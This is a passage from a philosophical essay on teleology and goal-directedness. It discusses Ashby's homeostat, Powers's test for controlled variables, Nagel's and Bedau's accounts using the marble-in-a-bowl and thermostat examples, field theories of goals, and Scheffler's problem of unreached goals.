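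Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It has two feedback loops. One responds to small changes as they come, as a thermostat does. The other acts only when a variable goes outside its limits, and it changes the settings that determine how the first loop responds. In a university lecture, Di Paolo (2006) connects the two loops with two kinds of disturbance that Ashby thought organisms meet: frequent small pushes, and occasional lasting changes in the conditions they have to act under.

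Suppose someone adds a second loop to the house with the crossed wires, a device that swaps the wires whenever the room goes below 15°C or above 25°C. It is 0°C outside and the room is slightly too warm, so the crossed wires keep the furnace burning. The room would heat up toward 40°C, but at 25°C the device swaps the wires, the furnace goes off, and the room cools to 20°C and stays there. The device leaves in place whichever wiring keeps the room within the limits, though it contains no information about which wiring is correct.

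One switch is enough to choose between two ways of wiring a furnace. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby calculated how quickly the number of arrangements grows as switches are added. Ten two-way switches allow over a thousand arrangements, and twenty allow over a million. Thirty-five would be enough to give a man ten new arrangements every second for seventy years.

The homeostat comes much closer than the thermostat to meeting Perry's requirements. He had reserved "purpose" for plastic or modifiable adjustment, and the homeostat keeps a way of responding because of its results. It still does not fit his provisional definition, because it has no expectations and finds a good arrangement only by leaving bad ones. One could also make Perry's complaint about the second loop, since the rule "swap the wires when outside these limits" is as fixed as the thermostat's rule. But a machine that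 could revise that rule would need a further rule for doing so. If having a fixed rule at some level excludes purpose, then people lack purpose too, provided that people are mechanisms. Perry's complaint is more convincing as a way of ranking systems by how much of their behaviour they can revise.

Ashby admitted that ultrastable systems often fail, but he did not count this against them because he wanted to copy the living brain, and a copy ought to fail where brains do. If an ultrastable system's limits do not match what it needs to survive, it may pursue the wrong goal or fail to act when in danger. For example, animals spit out strychnine because it is bitter, but have no defence against a tasteless poison. Ashby also described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times, her mother smelled burning and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove.

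### Powers's test for the controlled variable

The American physicist and electrical engineer William T. Powers, who applied control theory to human and animal behaviour from the 1950s, worked out a test for finding what an unfamiliar system is regulating. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* introduces it with the example of a man walking down a street. He may be getting exercise, breaking in new shoes or going to buy a newspaper, and he is certainly wearing out his soles. An observer cannot tell which of these he is trying to do just by watching him. But if he turns round when told that the corner shop has run out of newspapers and that there is a vending machine in the other direction, he was probably going to buy a newspaper.

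Powers set out the procedure in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial* (1995). It requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. An experimenter could apply it to the house like this:

1. Guess which variable the system controls, and work out what a disturbance would do to it if nothing opposed the disturbance. The guess is the temperature of the room. If the air outside falls from 0°C to −10°C and the heating stays at 4 kilowatts, the room should cool by 10 degrees.
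2. Let the disturbance happen and measure its effect. Powers required the effect to be at least ten times smaller than predicted, so the room may cool by no more than 1 degree. With the thermostat working, it stays close to 20°C.
3. Trace whatever is opposing the disturbance. Something must be supplying another 2 kilowatts, and it turns out to be the furnace, which now runs for three-quarters of the time. If a visitor had lit a stove, the result would reveal nothing about the thermostat.
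4. Find the sensor and stop it from registering the variable. Put the thermostat in an insulated box with a tiny heater that keeps it at 21°C. The furnace stays off and the room gets colder, which shows that the heating depended on sensing the temperature. If the furnace had gone on compensating, the guess would have been wrong.

Once the guess has passed the test, the experimenter can find the set point, which Powers called the reference level, by noting the value the variable keeps returning to, here 20°C.

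The system does not hold the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures steady, since that difference is 20 degrees on the milder day and 30 on the colder one. Nor does it control the temperature of every room. If the thermostat hangs in the hall and someone opens a bedroom window behind a closed door, the bedroom gets cold and the heating does not compensate. The box with the heater shows more precisely what the thermostat controls, which is the temperature at its own sensor. That is normally the temperature of the room, but a lamp beside the thermostat is enough to make the sensor warmer than the room.

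Powers's tenfold standard sets a cutoff on a property that varies continuously. Suppose a different heater's output rises by 3,800 watts for each degree the room is below 20°C. The room settles at 19°C when it is 0°C outside, and at 18.5°C when it is −10°C outside. The 10-degree drop outside cools the room by only half a degree, so the heater easily passes the test. If the output rises by only 200 watts per degree, the same drop cools the room by 5 degrees, from 10°C to 5°C. That heater fails the test, although it works by the same kind of feedback.

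### What an observer of inputs and outputs would miss

The house also shows why Powers thought psychologists had been looking for the wrong thing. An observer who wants to know how a thermostat's input affects its output might compare the room temperature with the fuel bill. Yin illustrates this with made-up data in which the room temperature hardly changes while the bill varies a lot, so no rule connects them. The bill varies with the outdoor temperature, which the thermostat never senses.

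In the house above, each degree of cold outside adds exactly 200 watts to the heating. That figure depends on the walls and windows, though an observer could mistake it for a law of the thermostat's behaviour. Better insulation would lower it, but switching to another make of thermostat that worked equally well would not change it. In a 1973 reply to his critics, reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (1989), Powers made the same point about animals. When an organism is controlling something, he argued, the connection an observer finds between stimulus and response reflects the physics of the organism's surroundings and reveals almost nothing about the organism itself.

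A demonstration with people supports him. A participant uses a computer mouse to keep a moving line level with a target while the program pushes the line up and down. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* reports one run in which the mouse movements almost perfectly mirrored the program's pushes (a correlation of −0.996), although the participant never saw the pushes separately. The correlation between the mouse and the line on the screen, which the participant did see, was only 0.179. The run shows that a strong correlation between a disturbance and a response is poor evidence that the person was responding to the disturbance directly, though a single run of a simple task does not show that all behaviour works this way.

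Yin and his colleagues used a disturbance to look for a controlled variable in rats. They trained six hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then raised the average number of presses per pellet from 5 to 20. The rats pressed faster and kept getting pellets at roughly the same rate. Yin concluded that they were controlling the rate of food. The result fits that conclusion, but the experiment did not include Powers's step of blocking the sensor, so the rats could have been controlling something that normally varies with the rate of food, such as how full they felt.

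### How much the test can settle

A failed test does not always mean that there is no control. If an experimenter tested the house at −25°C, each further degree of cold would cool the room by a full degree, just as if it had no thermostat. Yin remarks that a pigeon in a hurricane may move like a rock of the same mass. A defender could therefore excuse any failure by saying that the disturbance was too strong. For the house, this claim can be checked independently, because the temperature at which control will fail, −20°C, can be calculated from the furnace's capacity and the heat loss. A defender who cannot give such a figure has a weaker case.

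A successful test identifies one outcome as the goal without relying on what the designers wanted, which Taylor thought the cyberneticists could not do. But it does not prove that the thermostat has a purpose. Powers wrote that the test in effect defines what he meant by "control", and he then translated everyday words such as "goal" and "intention" into his term for the internal signal that sets the reference level. Taylor could accept every measurement and still reject this translation. The test also does not address whether a thermostat has beliefs about the temperature.

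Yin calls the thermostat a teleological machine but says it has no preferred temperature, because the preference belongs to whoever sets the dial. He argues that in organisms, the reference values come from inside. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* makes the same contrast between a driver, who can press a button to change the speed that a car's cruise control maintains, and a taxi passenger, who has to ask the driver to slow down.

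But being open to outside adjustment cannot be the whole difference. Ashby showed how easily something outside a system can change what it seeks. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps its own variables between 0 and 10, and receives information about an outside quantity *a* in the form 5*a* − 20. It will then hold *a* between 4 and 6. If the formula changes to 5*a* + 5, it will hold *a* between −1 and 1. Ashby thought a sex hormone in the blood could redirect a mammal's behaviour in much the same way, as a simple change that acts on a complicated nervous system. An experimenter might then be able to redirect the animal's behaviour by injecting a hormone, much as someone adjusts a thermostat by turning its dial.

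Removing the dial does not give the thermostat a preference. If the knob snaps off at 20°C, nobody can adjust the setting, but the thermostat works as before, and few people would say that 20°C had become its own choice. Yin gives a better basis for distinguishing animals from thermostats when he says that an animal's reference values serve variables, such as blood sugar, that it must keep within limits to live. A thermostat will hold a house at 5°C as readily as at 20°C, and neither temperature affects whether the thermostat survives.

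## The marble in a bowl and the equilibrium problem

The founders of cybernetics started from machines and asked which of them had purposes. Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel wanted a more general definition of goal-directedness that would fit a thermostat, a kidney and a person without mentioning minds or any particular kind of machinery. Sommerhoff set out his version in *Analytical Biology* (1950), Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and Nagel in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in lectures in 1977.

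Sommerhoff's central idea was "directive correlation". Suppose a cold front reaches a house with a thermostat. The front makes the house lose heat faster. It also cools the room slightly, which makes the furnace burn more. These two effects of the front cancel out, and they would still have cancelled out if the front had been a little milder or more severe. In Sommerhoff's terms, the furnace's response is directed at a steady temperature because the two effects cancel out over a range of possible disturbances.

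Braithwaite defined a system's "variancy" as the range of circumstances in which it would reach the same outcome, and he counted behaviour as plastic if that range included more than one set of circumstances. Both definitions depend on what a system would do in other conditions, so watching it reach its goal once is not enough to show that it meets them.

Okasha describes two rival views that Nagel compared with his own. On the intentional view, having a goal involves representing it in a mind, so a tadpole growing into a frog could be goal-directed only by analogy. Nagel found nothing in a tadpole's genes that resembled a desire. On the program view, which Ernst Mayr held, a process is goal-directed if an inner program such as DNA guides it. Nagel replied that a program also controls the knee jerk, which has no goal, and that people recognise goal-directed behaviour without inspecting any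 program. Okasha objects that how people recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. The distinction matters for the marble, because its outward behaviour might match a regulator's even though the two work differently inside.

Nagel called his position the system-property view. Suppes (1980), in a review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, lists its three requirements: the process must be plastic and persistent, and the variables that control it must be independent over their normal range. Nagel's main example was the water content of the blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If someone drinks a lot or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. Because this description does not mention purposes, Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, calls Nagel a deflationist, someone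 who thinks goal-directed systems are real but that ordinary mechanical terms can describe them completely.

### How the marble and the pendulum qualify

Bedau restates plasticity and persistence in terms of forces. A deflecting force moves a system away from its goal state, and a restoring force brings it back. Behaviour is plastic if restoring forces can have various strengths and directions, and persistent if, within limits, they eventually balance the deflecting forces. A marble in a bowl meets both requirements, because the further someone pushes it up the side, the harder the slope pushes it back. A damped pendulum, one that friction brings to rest, behaves the same way when gusts of wind disturb it.

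Bedau also includes the frictionless pendulum, whose equilibrium is a steady swing. This example is doubtful because knocking the pendulum permanently widens or narrows its swing. The pendulum persists toward its goal only if the goal is a swing of any size.

Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. One solution would be that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people are interested in the state it tends toward. Bedau raises three objections. The first two are that this would imply that no systems were goal-directed before people existed, and that undiscovered forms of life have no goals. The third is that caring very much whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

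*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalled that, before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because each was heading for its natural place. Nagel concluded that it was an open question whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis. Bedau assumes that nobody would think a marble or a pendulum is really goal-directed, but this common judgement may partly reflect three centuries of Newtonian physics. It could still be right, though its history is a reason to look for a difference in the systems themselves that would support it.

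### Nagel's repair and the Watt governor

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, tried to exclude the marble by requiring the controlling variables to be independent. At any given moment, any value of one variable must be compatible, within certain limits, with any value of the others. Okasha calls this requirement "orthogonality" and finds it somewhat obscure.

Nagel's example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine spins two heavy balls on hinged arms. If it runs too fast, the arms spread and partly close the steam valve. If it runs too slowly, the arms drop and open the valve. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two. If there were such a law, Nagel wrote, the engine and governor would not count as goal-directed.

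The marble seems different, because its position in the bowl determines how hard the slope pushes it back. But it is unclear which of a system's variables Nagel wanted to be independent, so Bedau tries several interpretations and then two further conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Bedau's case against it |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, and one hanging from a balloon |
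| S2 | At least two independent restoring forces govern it | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet |
| S3 | At least two independent restoring forces work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles, which it wrongly excludes |
| S4 | The deflecting forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most goal-directed systems, which it wrongly excludes |
| S5 | The same as S4, except for any balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl that someone could shatter |
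| S6 | The deflecting forces do not cause the restoring forces simply and directly | A pendulum with many elaborate additions |

### Do Bedau's refutations work?

The rubber and balloon pendulums are good counterexamples to S1. Temperature changes the length of the rubber band, and air pressure changes the height of the balloon, which slightly alters the pull of gravity on the bob. Each pendulum has two independent variables, but varying its length or height does not seem to give it a goal. S1 may be even weaker than Bedau says. A simple pendulum's position and speed are independent, since the bob can pass through a given point at any speed, and predicting its motion requires both. If speed counts as a variable, S1 does not exclude even the simple pendulum.

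S2 requires a second restoring force, and the magnet provides one. For small swings, the two forces add up. If gravity pulls the bob back with 1 newton for each metre of displacement and the magnet with 2, the bob moves as it would under a single force of 3 newtons per metre. It would be strange if the same motion had a goal when two forces produced it but not when one did. S2 also seems to exclude the governed steam engine, which has only one steam valve for correcting its speed.

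The case against S3 is less straightforward. Bedau argues that the kidneys and muscles do not coordinate with each other. Each responds only to the water in the blood, just as gravity and the magnet act separately on the bob. But he takes this example from Nagel's simplified physiology. In actual mammals, the brain monitors the blood's concentration and coordinates several responses, including thirst and a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. A defender could therefore say that real regulation of the blood's water does meet S3. Bedau's objection still has some force, because an animal whose kidneys and muscles responded separately would still regulate the water in its blood, and it is hard to see why that regulation should count as less goal-directed.

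S4 conflicts with persistence. A persistent system counteracts whatever disturbs it, so its restoring forces have to depend on the deflecting forces. A thermostat, for example, works only because the heating rises and falls with the heat loss.

Nagel proposed S5 to allow for this. It permits a balance between the forces as long as the system's structure, and not the laws of nature alone, brings it about. Bedau replies that the marble's restoring force depends on structure too. Near the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, a marble of weight W at a distance x from the lowest point experiences a restoring force of about Wx/R, which depends on the bowl's shape as well as on gravity. Slicing off the sides or shattering the bowl destroys the balance, just as disconnecting the governor does.

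This refutes S5 as Nagel worded it, but the governor and the bowl still differ. Disconnecting the governor leaves the steam available, and an operator could let it into the engine at whatever rate they chose, regardless of the engine's speed, whereas shattering the bowl removes the restoring force. Nagel could have required that the link between the error and the correction be breakable without destroying the means of correction. A magnet under a pendulum would fail this test, because it always pulls on the bob according to where the bob is. Bedau does not consider a condition of this kind.

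His argument against S6 is the weakest. He hangs a pendulum from a balloon, with a steel bob on a rubber band above an electromagnet, and suspends all this from the bob of a second pendulum. He puts everything in a gravity-free chamber, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the chamber's temperature depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of these additions do not come between the deflection and the restoring force. The traffic affects the length of the rubber band, and the waterfall supplies current, but if someone pushes the bob aside, the magnet still pulls it back directly.

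To meet S6, the pendulum would need some intermediate steps, such as a camera that measured the bob's displacement and a circuit that adjusted the magnet accordingly. But it would be about as reasonable to attribute a goal to that machine as to a thermostat, so the elaborate pendulum does not refute S6. However, S6 is vague about what counts as simple, and it may exclude the float valve in a toilet cistern, where the falling water lowers a float that opens the inlet.

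Bedau concludes that no condition of this type will solve the equilibrium problem. He offers a general argument for this in another paper, but the failure of these six conditions does not establish it, because a better condition might succeed. To find one, it helps to compare the marble with a heater that behaves as much like it as possible.

### The ball and the heater in equations

Imagine a ball in thick syrup on a slope that acts like a spring, pushing the ball back with a force k for each unit of distance x from the bottom. The syrup stops the ball from overshooting. If a steady push F acts on it and c measures the drag of the syrup, then:

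c × (rate of change of x) = F − kx

The ball stops where the two forces are equal, so its resting distance from the bottom is:

x = F/k

For example, a 5-gram marble in a bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres has a k of about 0.5 newtons per metre. A steady breeze that pushes it with 0.005 newtons holds it about 1 centimetre from the bottom, and the marble returns to the bottom when the breeze stops.

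Now give the house from the previous section, which loses 200 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, a heater whose power is proportional to the error: 1,800 watts for each degree the room is below its set point of 20°C. Let e be the number of degrees the room is below 20°C and D the number of degrees the outside air is below 20°C. The room is then D − e degrees warmer than outside. If C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, then:

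C × (rate of change of e) = 200(D − e) − 1,800e = 200D − 2,000e

This is the ball's equation with different letters. The outside cold provides the steady push, 200D, and the stiffness is 2,000 watts per degree. The house settles at:

e = 200D/2,000 = D/10

When it is 0°C outside, D is 20, so the room settles 2 degrees below the set point, at 18°C. The heater then supplies 3,600 watts, the same amount the house loses. At −10°C, D is 30, the room settles at 17°C, and the heater supplies 5,400 watts. Like Perry's candle flame, the house and the ball stay away from their undisturbed states for as long as the disturbance lasts.

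The heater accounts for 1,800 of the 2,000 watts per degree, and the walls for the other 200. With constant heating, a 10-degree drop outside would cool the room by 10 degrees. With the heater varying its output, the same drop cools the room by only 1 degree, which just meets Powers's tenfold standard. The marble meets it too, since the same steady breeze would push it off a level table.

Anyone who recorded only the error over time therefore could not tell the ball from the heater. If the heater has a goal and the ball does not, the reason must lie in what produces the behaviour.

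### What still separates them

The heater uses fuel to supply the 3,600 watts that keep the house at 18°C, and without them the house would cool to 0°C. A marble that has settled 1 centimetre up the slope needs no energy to stay there. A difference of this sort is central to Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), which interprets a goal as an attractor far from equilibrium, meaning a state that a system tends toward but that is not a state of rest in balance with its surroundings. Heylighen argues that this explains plasticity, persistence and negative feedback.

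Heylighen's account excludes the marble, but it does not seem to exclude Perry's candle flame, which keeps its shape by burning wax. Bedau mentions another awkward case, the vortex over a bathtub drain, which lasts only while water flows into it. Having a goal may well require an energy supply, but many things that seem to have no goal use an energy supply too.

An adjustable set point does little to distinguish the heater from the marble in a bowl. If someone turns the heater's dial from 20°C to 22°C when it is 0°C outside, the room settles at 19.8°C instead of 18°C. The bowl can also be adjusted, since tilting it by about 6 degrees moves its lowest point by 1 centimetre, the same distance the breeze moved the marble. In the marble's equation, a tilt has the same effect as a push. Similarly, the room would have settled at 19.8°C with the dial left at 20°C if the air outside had warmed to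 18°C.

Engineers can remove the heater's steady error with integral control, which keeps a running total of the error and adds heat in proportion to that total. As long as the room is even slightly too cold, the total and the heating keep growing. They can stop growing only when the error is zero, so the room settles at exactly 20°C. The running total then holds the heater at 4,000 watts when it is 0°C outside and at 6,000 watts when it is −10°C.

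A fixed bowl cannot return the marble to the centre under a steady push F, because the marble comes to rest at a distance F/k from it. That would take a motor that kept tilting the bowl for as long as the marble was off centre. This difference in ability is real, but it is a poor test for having a goal. An ordinary on-off thermostat keeps no running total of the error, and neither does the common type of radiator valve that opens in proportion to the error. It would be odd to say that such a valve had no goal until someone added an integrator.

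The most useful difference between the heater and the marble is that the heater has a separate sensor. If someone warms the sensor, as in Powers's test, the heater shuts down while the room gets cold. The marble has no part that can be manipulated in this way, because its actual position determines the force on it. In a paper that Stephen Downes quotes, Jonathan Hill and colleagues argue that living things start and stop goal-directed actions in response to markers for their goals, not to the goals themselves. The sensor's temperature is such a marker, and it can differ from the room's temperature.

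S5 missed this same difference, since moving the sensor breaks the link between the room and the heating without damaging the heater. But the distinction has borderline cases. Some small electric heaters use a ceramic whose resistance rises steeply as it gets hot, so the current falls and the ceramic stays near one temperature. The ceramic is both the sensor and the heater. If a separate sensor is required, this heater belongs with the marble, even though it does the job of a thermostat.

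The Earth is a more serious problem for this criterion. Over very long periods, a warmer climate speeds up the chemical weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet. The rocks act as a separate sensor. If someone could chill them without chilling anything else, weathering would slow and the planet would warm. Few people would say that the Earth therefore has a goal. The presence of a separate sensor distinguishes correcting an error from merely settling, which is a good reason to treat the heater and the marble differently, but someone who denies that the Earth has a goal needs a further condition.

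### Bedau's appeal to value

Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its behavior lacks value. It can roll to the bottom of the bowl without benefiting anything. A woodpecker, by contrast, benefits from its search for grubs, and people benefit from an engine that runs at a steady speed. He supports this with two cases in which the marble and bowl become useful without changing.

In one of Bedau's two cases, the marble and bowl form an organ in an animal. The animal keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom, so the organ helps it sense its position. In the other, people put the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to test how stable the surface is. Bedau says that the marble and bowl now have a function and belong to a goal-directed system. Their motion obeys the same laws as before, so he concludes that the benefit is at least part of the reason for the change.

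Bedau explains benefit in terms of interests. Something is good for a plant if it promotes the plant's survival and flourishing, whether or not anybody cares about the plant. The bathtub vortex depends on water to keep going, but water is not good for it, because it has no interests. This resembles Hans Jonas's objection that a torpedo needs nothing. But Bedau also counts benefits to users, so a machine without needs can still be part of a goal-directed system.

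In both of Bedau's examples, adding someone who benefits also adds something that can correct errors. An animal with a sense of balance uses it to move its body, and a person who learns that a table is unstable can do something about it. So the goal might come from the correction and not from the benefit. Bedau replies that making the system larger and more complex is not enough, because a complicated solar system could contain a marble in a bowl without having any goal. This rules out complexity as the explanation, but the solar system does not use the marble's position to correct anything, so error correction could still explain the goal.

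Real animals have organs much like the one he imagines. A shrimp senses which way is up from grains that rest on sensitive hairs in a small chamber. In 1893 the physiologist Alois Kreidl got shrimps to take up iron filings instead of their usual grains. When he held a magnet above them, they turned upside down. The filings were only responding to the magnet, much like the ones William James described. The shrimps had the goal of staying upright, and the magnet gave them a false signal about which way was up. The organ served that goal as a sensor.

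The weathering of rock benefits many living things by keeping the climate within limits, yet it does not seem to have a goal. Bedau could accept this, since he treats value as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness and says that it must play an appropriate role. But that leaves unexplained what role would be appropriate, which someone trying to classify the Earth would need to know.

Value may not even be necessary. If a thermostat keeps heating an abandoned house, nobody benefits. Bedau allows for such cases in a note, saying it can be enough that an appropriate person intended or believed that the behaviour would be of value. This covers the thermostat but not a moth that keeps returning to a lamp until it dies. The moth gains nothing, and nobody intended it to behave that way. Bedau could say that the moth's way of steering is usually good for it, but then whether its present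 behaviour has a goal would depend on what happens on other occasions.

Some philosophers would object that value is not part of the natural world. Bedau answers that his view only ties the status of goals to the status of value, so someone who thinks people project value onto nature can say the same about goals. He adds that biologists can investigate whether water makes a plant healthier. These answers are reasonable, but accepting them means giving up much of the appeal of Nagel's theory, which was meant to identify goal-directed systems without first deciding which things have interests.

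### Goals as guidance by a larger field

In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some degree, the verdict that Nagel and Bedau tried to avoid. Alex Flint likewise counts a ball in a basin as an optimizing system. McShea and Babcock treat plasticity and persistence only as signs of goal-directedness, so they want to explain how anything manages to show them. On his website, McShea notes that natural selection explains where a bacterium's machinery came from but does not steer the bacterium while it swims.

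Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, answer that something larger surrounds the bacterium and guides it, which they call a field. The bacterium's field is the food spreading through the water, and a homing torpedo's is the sound of the target ship. The torpedo is plastic because it can start anywhere in the sound, and persistent because the sound is still there after a current drags the torpedo off course. Dung beetles need to roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line before other beetles steal them. At night they keep straight by using a much larger field, the Milky Way.

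McShea and Babcock contrast an old mechanical watch, which stays slow until somebody resets it, with a modern one that corrects itself using signals from a phone. They consider the modern watch goal-directed because the signals reach it wherever it goes, and a ball in a bowl goal-directed because the gravitational field guides it to the bottom. They say much the same of a hurricane, which forms over a large region of warm, moist air and restores itself after disturbances.

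The ball is only slightly goal-directed because it has no further levels of guidance inside it. A beetle has many, such as a nervous system that directs its muscles and hormones that direct its growth. McShea and Babcock compare the ball to a tent, which is a single barrier against the weather, and the beetle to a house with rooms, dressers and drawers. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) reserve "agency" for direction by fields inside a thing, and measure it by the number of these fields and how deeply they are nested. They can therefore say that the ball has a goal without calling it an agent.

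Babcock and McShea also have a reason for not calling everything goal-directed. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, they compare a ball in a funnel with one in a tube that it barely fits. Bumps in the funnel can knock the first ball off its path, but it still reaches the bottom, so they count it as goal-directed. The second ball can hardly deviate, so it has almost nothing to recover from, and they don't count it as goal-directed. They admit that their verdict on the funnel is counterintuitive, but suggest that the ball's movement toward the bottom would seem more mysterious if it were less familiar.

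This distinction partly answers Nagel's worry that the term would apply to nearly everything, but fields are very easy to find. Babcock and McShea count any physical structure that encloses something smaller and can influence it, including the skin of a balloon and an advertising campaign. For the ball, they name gravity as the field, which is wrong or at least incomplete. Gravity pulls straight down everywhere in the bowl, so the slope of the bowl determines which way the ball rolls. The bowl is larger than the ball and surrounds it, so they could easily include the bowl in the field.

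McShea and Babcock's measure of the degree of goal-directedness faces the kind of objection that Bedau raised against complexity. Suppose the ball is hollow and contains a bead that rolls to the lowest point inside it. The hollow ball has a level of guidance that a solid ball lacks, but nobody would say that it pursues the bottom of the bowl with more purpose. McShea and Babcock count only "relevant" levels, and presumably the bead is not relevant because it does not help to direct the ball. In that case, one has to decide which levels contribute to the goal before counting them.

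Another difficulty is that the same field can guide different things in opposite directions. Babcock and McShea say the field directs the bacterium, because nothing inside the bacterium contains information about where the food is. But a lamp that attracts a moth repels a cockroach. Both insects can locate the lamp by its light, and their nervous systems determine whether they approach or avoid it. Rózsahegyi made a similar point about steering equipment that could keep a ship on its route or turn it off course.

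A solid ball has no inner mechanism that could make it climb out of the bowl, so its surroundings determine both where the bottom is and whether the ball goes there. The theory therefore fits the ball better than it fits the bacterium or the torpedo, whose goals depend partly on their internal mechanisms.

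## The cat at an empty mousehole and the problem of unreached goals

A cat crouching at a mousehole plainly has a goal, even if it never catches anything. Most people deny that the marble has one, although it reaches the bottom of its bowl every time. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler used the cat against definitions that tie having a goal to receiving feedback from it or reaching it. He discussed unreached goals in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958) and described the cat in his book *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). Taylor had mentioned missing goals in 1950, in his dispute with Rosenblueth and Wiener, but Scheffler took the problem further.

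### The missing mouse and the bowl of cream

In Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a hole and no mouse comes out. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that signals from the goal must direct purposeful behaviour "at some time", but if the hole is empty, there is no mouse to send them. They could reply that the cat heard a mouse there yesterday, before it moved out. That reply fails if no mouse has ever lived in the hole, and the cat may crouch in the same way in either case.

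Braithwaite's definition also has trouble with the empty hole, because the cat's actual circumstances are outside the range in which it would reach its goal. An observer can credit this cat with a goal only by relying on past occasions when similar behaviour succeeded. Lowell Nissen, another critic, called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories. They give no basis for attributing a goal to something that has never succeeded, such as a machine that always overshoots the light it is chasing, or a chemist who spends years looking for an element that does not exist.

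Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop the requirement that behaviour reach its goal, but then there are too many goals the behaviour might have. If a mouse were added to the scene, a chain of events would lead from the cat's crouching to a caught mouse, and if a bowl of cream were added within the cat's range, another chain would lead from the same crouching to the cream. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. It can arise even when the mouse and the cream are both present, as they may be when a cat crouches in a kitchen.

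In *Teleology*, Tugby gives the example of a baby who cried at night while his parents slept through it. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Tugby argues that if having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits all three goals equally well, then there is no fact, even an unknown one, about which goal the baby had.

The difficulty does not depend on the cat or the baby having a mind. When it is −25°C outside, the furnace in the house described earlier runs all the time and keeps the rooms at only 15°C. It would do the same with the dial at 18°C, 20°C or 24°C. Someone who watched the house for a week of such weather could not tell the thermostat's setting, and if they judged by results, they would conclude that its goal was 15°C.

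### What the cat would do

The natural repair is to define a goal by what the system would do in other circumstances. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield considered this on Braithwaite's behalf in 1976. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives a simple version, in which the cat's crouching has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse by persistent means if one came out of the hole. "Persistent means" includes giving chase if the mouse runs. The definition does not require that a mouse exist. It also works for the thermostat, because if the weather warmed to 0°C, the furnace would begin to switch on and off around whichever temperature the dial was set to.

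But suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon, which it much prefers, as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and would not catch it, even though it is waiting for a mouse now.

Tugby points out that philosophers have met the same problem with dispositions, which are properties such as fragility and solubility that a thing can have without ever showing them. In 1994 C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to the claim that a wire is live if and only if current would flow into any conductor that touched it. He imagined a machine, the "electro-fink", that cuts off the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until something touches it, even though no current would flow if something did.

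Nissen had published similar cases in 1981. In one, a man has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In another, someone means to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle at once. The man at the door is a weak counterexample as described, because persistence only means coping with disturbances within limits, and he might still deal patiently with a stiff key. To be a strong counterexample, he would have to be ready to give up at any obstacle. He would then be an extreme case of Okasha's point that people who give up easily can still have goals.

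David Lewis proposed in 1997 that a test for a disposition should also suppose that the thing keeps, for long enough, the internal property responsible for the disposition. The electro-fink is then no longer a counterexample, because it works by removing that property. For the cat, the question would be what it would do if a mouse appeared and certain facts about its body and mind stayed the same.

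Those facts are easy to list for a thermostat, whose wiring and dial have to stay as they are. They are harder to list for the cat, because its brain has to change for it to react to the mouse. So the defender has to say which features must stay fixed, and the obvious candidate is the cat's desire for a mouse. But that relies on the idea that the definition was supposed to explain. Tugby leaves this question aside because he thinks other counterexamples defeat the amended definition anyway, but it may be the most serious problem for the amendment.

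### The bird that wounds and the uranium that does not react

In some of these counterexamples, nothing inside the thing changes. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium. In 1984, Douglas Ehring described a corresponding case for goals, in which a bird of prey systematically misses its mark, so it generally wounds its prey without killing it. Tugby suggests that the prey might cast strange shadows that disorient the bird. The bird is trying to kill, and its body and brain are unchanged, but if prey appeared, the bird would not kill it.

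In another group of cases, the definition attributes dispositions or goals to things that do not have them. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck. Someone nearby hates the noise and would tear the dish apart on hearing it. The dish would therefore break if struck, so the simple definition wrongly counts it as fragile. Similarly, Ehring's bird would persistently wound whatever it hunted, so the definition implies that it has the goal of wounding. The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the definition implies that the goal of its crouching is to get cream.

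Ehring's case works only because he stipulates that the bird's goal is to kill. With a real bird, one could watch what it did after wounding something. If it attacked again, a defender could use this to show that wounding was not the goal. If it flew away every time, it would be much less clear that the bird had been trying to kill.

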